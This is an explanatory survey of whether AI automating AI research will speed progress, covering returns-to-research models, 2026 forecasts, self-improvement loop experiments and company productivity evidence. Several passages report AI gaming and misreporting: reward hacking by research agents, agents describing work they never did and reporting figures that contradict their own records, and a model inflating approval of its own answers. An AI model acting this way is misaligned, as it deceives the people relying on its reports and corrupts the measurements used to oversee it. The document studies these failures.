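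Each of these reasons is plausible, but the authors acknowledge that the factors attached to them are mostly guesses. The ceiling also matters long before software reaches it, because in the simulation r falls steadily from its starting value to zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. With the median ceiling of 11 years' worth of progress, acceleration ends after a little under two years' worth.

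### Help from chips and other industries

A shortage of computing power would limit AI research less if AI also helped to design and make chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives rough probabilities that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration alone, ignoring regulation and other human barriers: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The last figure is high because robots that can build chip factories could also build more robots, and twice as many robots could build at least twice as much.

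The three authors add up the r values of all the loops that are running. If software contributed 0.9 and chip technology 0.2, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they would pass 1. On this basis, they put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. They note that some problems would weaken all three loops, such as extra intelligence helping little with research.

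Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek apply the same idea more widely in a model of linked research sectors. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they found that automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result, provided that AI took over new tasks fast enough.

The result suggests that modest automation elsewhere can push a software loop past the threshold if it is already close, so the exact value of r for software matters less over several years. It gives less support to forecasts of an explosion within months, because factories and machines take time to build.

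### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

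The change rests largely on METR's assessment of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The group infers from it that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that its *AI 2027* scenario had projected for five months later. If AI accounted for half the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, instead of the 80% that METR suggests, the figure would be 1.4.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they no longer rely only on time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. Their preferred method tracks how much faster AI makes software engineers. They subtract 1 from that speed-up, estimate how often the remainder doubles and extend the trend to forecast a date. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, for example, the remainder is 0.5, and its next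 three doublings bring speed-ups of 2, 3 and 5.

This measure is closer to the feedback loop than a test score is, but Amdahl's law applies to it. If AI could speed up only 80% of an engineer's work, the trend might look exponential for several doublings and then flatten as it approached a fivefold speedup. The extrapolation therefore assumes that AI will keep taking over the slow parts of the job, which is another form of Tadepalli's capability condition.

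Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the chess study behind one of the main estimates of r, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to Patel, both think even the lower figure calls for serious planning.

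Part of the gap comes from disagreement about when AI will be able to do all the work. An explosion that needs full automation can't happen in 2027 if AI can't do some essential task until 2040. The rest comes from disagreement about how far software could then improve without more chips. Forethought reports that in 2025 Erdil and a co-author, Barnett, doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden put the limit on software progress at least six orders of magnitude away, and they expect the explosion to last for several.

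These forecasts therefore differ mainly in how well they assume abundant AI labour can make up for whatever remains scarce, whether human work or computing power for experiments. Even if r was high when people did the research, the loop stalls if the elasticity of substitution is low. Trammell proposes testing this more directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. If every group also had the same chips for its experiments, the results would show how soon extra AI labour stops helping.

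## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

Researchers have built many small feedback loops in which an AI system proposes changes to an AI system, tests them and keeps those that raise a score. A rising score shows that the loop has improved the system being changed, but not that the loop has become better at producing improvements, which compounding requires. The score can keep rising even if the system being changed has no role in making the changes.

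The improver is the part of the loop that proposes and selects changes. Researchers can test whether it has got better by giving an old and a new improver the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing the results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this a swap test. For gains to compound, the new improver's advantage would also have to grow over repeated swap tests. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 26 claimed a better improver, but only four of those 26 had compared improvers from the same starting point and on the same budget.

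### What a loop can change

The easiest part of an AI system to change is the harness, the code around a model that contains its instructions, memory, tools and rules for deciding what to try next. A new harness can be used without retraining the model, so a loop can test many versions in a day. A loop can also change the training recipe, but then every test needs a training run. It can change a model's weights, for example by training the model on its own successful attempts. It can also rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. A faster kernel makes a model cheaper to train or run, but not more capable.

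*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these options on a small open model from the Qwen family, giving each the same budget. Changing only the harness raised the model's average score on four tests of programming, science and mathematics by 6.6 points, and changing only the weights raised it by 3.9. A system that chose when to change the harness, the weights or the training data raised it by 10.9.

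### One loop, step by step

AIDE², which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, consists of two agents. The inner agent works on research tasks, such as training a model to reach a high score, and the outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. Each round has four steps:

1. The outer agent reads the code and scores of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite of the best one.
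2. The rewritten agent tackles a fixed set of tasks with a fixed amount of money for each. It sees a public score for every attempt and chooses one solution to hand in.
3. A test program scores these solutions on data the agent has never seen and averages the results.
4. If the average beats the previous best, the outer agent edits the new version in the next round. Otherwise it goes back to the old one.

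The fixed budget prevents a rewrite from winning just by spending more. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company behind AIDE² had developed over two years. One change made the inner agent pursue several approaches at once instead of always refining the best solution so far. Another gave the inner agent a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full history, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter.

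The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. On a separate set of tasks, its rate of reward hacking (raising the measured score without achieving the real aim) was 32%, down from 55% for the first version.

The loop accepted seven rewrites, in rounds 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not come faster as the run went on. There was little reason to expect them to, because the main run used a fixed outer agent to improve the inner one. The outer agent was the human-built one and ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agent ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

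### Three earlier systems

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented in 2023, did rewrite its own improver. It started as a short program that prompted a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the program its own code to improve. With GPT-4, it wrote versions of itself that used established search methods such as genetic algorithms. Its average result on a test problem rose over a few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. The study is one of the four that ran a full swap test, and Chen and colleagues classify the result as mixed.

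Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It sped up one kernel used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut the models' total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so this is a feedback loop, but a weak one. If each cycle cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 cycles, and DeepMind expected each cycle to take months.

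*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that began as a simple coding agent and edited its own code, while its underlying language models stayed the same. The system kept an archive of every version that still worked, because a mediocre version may lead to a better one several steps later. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

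The researchers assumed that an agent that programs better will also be better at rewriting itself, since rewriting an agent is a programming task. The system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes, which supports this assumption. But that comparison is weaker evidence than a swap test, because the improvers were working on different agents as the two runs diverged. Differences between those agents could explain part of the gap.

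### Speeding up the training of small models

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a loop in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the loss falls. Karpathy reported that in about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, the kept changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent had found them on a model with 12 layers, and they also worked on one with 24.

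Other tests use the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. In a 2026 experiment by Prime Intellect, the best system, running on Claude Fable 5, took 8.7 days to cut the number of training steps to 2,726. The best human entry needed 2,600, though nobody had yet rechecked it under the same rules. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the experiment among those in which agents beat a human baseline, so whether the system beat humans depends on which human entry it is compared with.

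These experiments show that agents can find real improvements to training when each test is quick and the score is clear. They don't test compounding, because the models the agents train are far too weak to take over the research. AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 machine-learning research tasks from Bespoke Labs, better measures the pace of improvement because it tracks how fast an agent raises a hidden test score over 24 hours. Giving the same tasks to each generation of a self-improving agent would show whether its progress was speeding up.

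### Putting the improved system in charge

Srikanth and colleagues tried promoting a self-improved agent to the outer loop, which they called an ignition test. They took the best version of AIDE² from the first 50 rounds and improved it for another 50, using that version to lead three runs and the human-built agent to lead the other three. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The self-improved agent came close to its final score after about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for the human-built one, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to say that either was better. Progress would accelerate only if the new agent were better at improving agents than the one that made it.

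*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of an AI system becoming better at making improvements. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed procedure wrote the instructions for each self-modification. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too. The researchers developed improvers on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for simulated robots. They then used them on a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

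In 50 rounds, the developed improvers raised the median grading score from 0 to 0.63, while the original improver typically produced no gain. Transferring only the improver and starting from the original grading agent still gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 from transferring only the agent it had produced, so the improver accounted for nearly all of the benefit. The improver had gained a memory of past attempts and a way to track which changes had worked.

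The contrast is partly due to the low starting point. The original grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so fixing the format would produce a large gain. In a longer test of 200 rounds, both sides could keep rewriting their improvers. The side that started with a developed improver had a head start, but the side that started with the original had almost caught up by the end, scoring 0.61 against 0.64. The difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues accept that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

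Tan and colleagues give the best record of gains per round. After one round of improvement, they made two copies of the system. The original improver kept working on one copy, and an updated improver worked on the other. Each round in the table had the same budget and included many separate changes.

| Average gain in points | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 and 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
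| Original improver | 10.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| Updated improver from round 2 | 10.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 26.2 |

The second round is a proper swap test, and in it the updated improver gained almost 50% more than the original. Updating it drew on a separate budget. Gains shrank with both improvers, but more slowly with the updated one. Between rounds 2 and 5, each gain averaged about 52% of the previous one with the original improver and 58% with the updated improver. If the gains kept shrinking at those rates, the totals would level off at about 21 points with the original and 28 with the updated improver.

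The same happened when six frontier models improved their own harnesses. Their average score on a test of work in a computer terminal rose from 80.0% to 91.3% over three rounds, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The odds of success, calculated from the average scores, also rose by less each round (72%, then 32%, then 15%), so the percentage scale alone doesn't explain the slowdown.

### Whether weak models can start the loop

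The failure of GPT-3.5 in the Self-Taught Optimizer suggests that this kind of self-improvement works only above some threshold of ability. A model that often writes faulty code may damage its own improver, which then does worse in the next round. A modestly better model could avoid this and make steady gains.

By 2026 small models were above any such threshold, at least for work on harnesses and training. The Qwen model in Tan's experiment has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. In its first round it gained 8.3 points on the terminal test, while the frontier models gained an average of 7.3, though it started from a much lower score. It did every step of its own loop, from diagnosing failures to scheduling changes, so the gain did not come from a stronger model's advice.

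A system can be capable enough to make gains without being capable enough for those gains to compound. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to get stuck or to break through. These loops produced useful gains and then slowed down, with both small and frontier models. A much stronger model might still break through, but there is no sign so far that the gains shrink less in stronger models. Among the six frontier models, those with lower starting scores generally kept more of their first-round pace, probably because their harnesses had more left to fix.

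### Open-ended research

In all these loops, the AI system has a score to raise. In much of AI research, someone first has to decide what to measure and what evidence would settle a question. In August 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on this kind of research, using two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

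The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. The agents proposed sensible ideas but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and they presented weak negative results as important findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

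A repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or poor agent software caused them. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Either bias could lower a grade, but the papers also broke basic rules, such as the conference's page limit.

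Later models have done better on honesty, but they have not yet solved the wider problem. In October 2026 Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. For nearly every original paper, one of its authors had proposed the direction of the follow-up and set the conditions for success. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of the 15 problems, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5. The other agents never passed it.

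This standard is strict, since one failed condition was enough to reject a paper. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own work. The result is indirect evidence about AI research, because most of the 15 problems came from physics, chemistry and other natural sciences, and only three were about machine learning for science.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents also chose what to study. Two AI reviewers rated the five final papers fairly high for correctness but lower for novelty. One rated all five good enough for a conference workshop, but neither rated any of them clearly good enough for the more selective main programme.

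If AI systems remain weak at this kind of work, people will have to keep choosing the questions and judging the answers, so how fast AI improves AI will depend on people.

### Few rounds, fixed tests and frozen models

The longest of these experiments ran for a few hundred rounds, and the one with the best record of gains per round had only five. Luck matters a great deal over such short runs. Two repeats of the AIDE² experiment accepted two and four rewrites, compared with seven in the main run. Only 22% of the studies that Chen and colleagues examined repeated the whole loop and checked the results independently. That share is approximate because an AI assistant did most of the classifying and people checked only a sample.

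Choosing the best of many noisy scores creates an apparent gain even when nothing has improved. If 99 rewrites are all as good as the original and the test's random error has a standard deviation of one point, the best-scoring rewrite will appear about 2.5 points better. Testing the winner on new tasks removes this bias, but only 60% of the studies had clearly done so. A loop can also raise its judge's scores without improving the answers. Chen's team describes a model that became increasingly likely to approve its own answers while their true accuracy stayed the same.

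A high score on a fixed test may also be a poor guide to which agent to build on. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November survey of the field, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite work showing that an agent's current score does not always match how productive its descendants are. The survey covers many systems that pass improved agents, memories or search strategies to later generations. But Liu, Feng and colleagues treat the controlled comparisons of improvers, including those of Tan and Srikanth, as evidence about particular settings, not as proof that self-improvement can keep accelerating.

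In most of these loops, the underlying model never changes. Tan's team calls a loop that learns nothing from outside a "closed amplifier", because it can only make better use of abilities the model already has. In their experiment, the small model's weights did change, but only through limited additional training. A new base model could allow further improvement, and the shrinking gains in these experiments do not show how much. Zhang and colleagues imagined that the Darwin Gödel Machine could eventually rewrite its own training code and train a new model, but left this out because it takes so much computing power.

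The expense of large training runs also makes it hard to know which discoveries matter for frontier models. Karpathy's changes still helped in a model with twice as many layers, but frontier training runs use many orders of magnitude more computing power. Changes that only help at large scale will look useless in a five-minute test, so a loop that learns only from small models may become very good at improving small models but not large ones.

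## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies run a far larger feedback loop than any experiment with self-improving agents, because their researchers now use AI every day to build the next models. People often confuse four measures of how much this helps:

- the share of code that AI writes
- the share of research tasks that AI completes
- how much faster individual researchers work
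- how much faster AI capabilities improve

Each of these can rise without the next. An agent may write 80% of a program while an engineer plans it, corrects it and gets it to run, so AI has written most of the code without completing the task. Agents may complete half of a team's tasks without saving much time, if people have to check every result or would not otherwise have done those tasks. Researchers who work faster may spend longer waiting for computing power. If labour has a weight of one-third in research output, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, researchers who work four times as fast raise output only about 1.6-fold.

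### Code written and agents used

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

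Favaro and Clark say the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because counting lines of code measures quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also goes into work that people would have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have done it without Claude, so Anthropic did not save four years of research. The extra code has also made human code review a new bottleneck.

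Use of agents has grown faster still. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, put the median researcher's use in mid-August at more than $600 a day at public prices. The research organisation was then running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) put the daily figure at $2,400, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. These figures measure the inputs to research, not its output, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly.

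### Tasks that agents complete

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents succeed. For the September report, it used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks researchers had given agents, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November report's estimates for tasks completed without human help.

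| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The 46% is a share of the tasks researchers chose to hand over, not of all research. If researchers learn which tasks suit agents, the rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If they respond to better agents by handing over harder tasks, the rate understates the improvement. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human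 intervention.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This doesn't show that Claude was ahead of OpenAI's agents, because Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were instead of by length and used a Claude model as the judge.

The strongest results come from work where people set the goal and the scoring method in advance. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

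In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers in about a week of work. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method also did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

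Favaro and Clark also tried to measure research judgement. They found 129 moments in real sessions at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude model that knew how the session ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Newer models seem better at spotting a way out of a mistake, but the test doesn't show that they have better judgement than the researchers.

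### How much faster researchers work

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

The best-known evidence on this is a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects and asked them to list real tasks, 246 in total. It then randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that it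 had cut their time by 20%.

The developers thought AI cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. The slowdown itself is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker and these developers knew their code unusually well. But the gap between felt and measured speed is a reason to distrust later surveys. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, but if they did, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold.

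METR began a second trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included a small slowdown. METR considered the data unreliable because some developers stayed out of the trial or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. This problem makes such trials harder to run as the tools get more useful.

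METR has therefore also used surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite one from May 2026 in which technical workers reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains. In a review of Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Surveys are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size, and the reported gains have clearly risen.

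### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Only the fourth measure, the speed of progress itself, covers the whole loop. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside attempt to measure it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

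METR estimates that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

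METR's view that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is a judgement rather than a measurement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration. This rules out one alternative explanation, but growth in computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli corrected for, could still contribute.

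The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold close to it. As Cotra explains, the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. An estimate of 1.9 with a range that extends well above and below 2 is too uncertain to settle the disagreement.

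METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much each gain in capability must add

Even a doubling in the pace of progress could be a one-time gain. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each gain in capability would have to add to research for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their condition is

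r × m × s > 1

where r is the returns to research, m is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and s is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by one log point, or 2.7-fold.

They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and computing power for experiments had each roughly tripled every year. They took s to be about 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training computing power. This assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more computing power. The condition then requires

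m > 1 / 6.5 = 0.154

or about 15%. In other words, one more ECI point takes about 15% more efficiency, and with r at 1 that takes about 15% more research. The loop sustains itself only if each point supplies at least as much extra research effort as the next point needs.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At the time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers now produce four times as much with AI, as Anthropic's staff reported, then the average gain per point is

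4^(1/16) − 1 = 9%.

That is well below 15%, so on this estimate the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

The true average is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would average only about 4% per point. If labour has a weight of one-third in total research effort, even a fourfold gain in labour raises that total by only about 3% per point. The calculation also combines the ECI score of one model, Opus 4.8, with a survey about another, Mythos Preview.

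But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If the first eight points raised engineers' output only 1.2-fold, the last eight must have raised it 3.3-fold, or about 16% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising because early models were of almost no use to researchers. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests OpenAI values the agents' work much more than before, though falling prices or easier access could also have contributed to the growth.

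The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on r. The next table applies the same formula to other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research input grows threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining at small scale) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at frontier scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
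| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (pretraining and later stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (pretraining and later stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest of these rates, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends as much on the rate of algorithmic progress as on how useful AI is to researchers.

### Evidence since September

The AI Futures Project infers from METR's assessment that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which allows a rough check on the 9%. Some of the extra research duplicates other work, so research effort must have risen by more than that, about 2.4-fold if λ is 0.6. That is a little over 5% per ECI point if the increase is spread over 16 points, or about 11% if it all came in the last eight.

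Both figures are below 15%, but the uncertainty is large. At the top of METR's range, where progress is three times as fast, the gain over the last eight points would be about 20%. The check also ignores that later discoveries are harder, so the true gain in effort would be larger. But if AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli estimates, the gain would be much smaller.

In OpenAI's new figures, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed alone doubled between March and October, which supports the view that AI's usefulness is rising. But converting this into a gain per ECI point would require knowing how much time the completed tasks saved and how much of the research process they covered.

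Kaplan's statement about the computing power used to train Claude affects the threshold instead, because it suggests a higher r and so a lower required gain. The rapid growth in agent use has the opposite effect. Agents are a research input that Cunningham and colleagues left out for lack of data. If research input has been growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the required gain is higher.

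The new evidence makes it more likely that the loop is close to the threshold, but doesn't show that the loop has crossed it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That matters for forecasts because a shortage of something other than AI labour had seemed most likely to stop the gain per point from rising.

### What companies have not published

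Companies choose which figures to release. They have reasons to look productive to investors, customers and recruits, but also to keep their best evidence secret. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have ended the debate.

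The published records are also hard to compare. Tadepalli notes that each developer reports different statistics and that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated research. OpenAI, for example, tracks the length of tasks, while Anthropic tracks merged code and how open-ended tasks are. A company could also give outsiders a misleading picture by dropping measures that have stopped rising. OpenAI has argued that governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, a requirement that would make such selective reporting harder.

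Cunningham and colleagues name three gaps that matter most: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending divides between inputs, and how much AI contributes directly to new discoveries. Among other things, they ask companies to publish:

- the computing power used to train models since 2024, including post-training
- estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales
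- spending over time on staff, data, experiments and the running of AI agents for research
- the share of technical advances that AI produced
- results from AI systems working alone on real problems in training language models, compared with people and mixed teams given the same budget
- randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity
- interviews with staff about where AI is still weak at research

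METR compared developers with and without AI, which measures the total benefit of the tools. To measure the gain per ECI point, a company would instead have to compare researchers who use its newest model with researchers who use the previous one. Few researchers would refuse to take part, because nobody would have to work without AI. But the difference between the two models may be small, so the trial would need many tasks.

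Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. If managers expected little from extra researchers alone but a great deal from doubling both, a shortage of computing power would probably limit what additional AI labour could achieve. These answers would have the same weakness as other self-reports, but they would cost almost nothing to collect.
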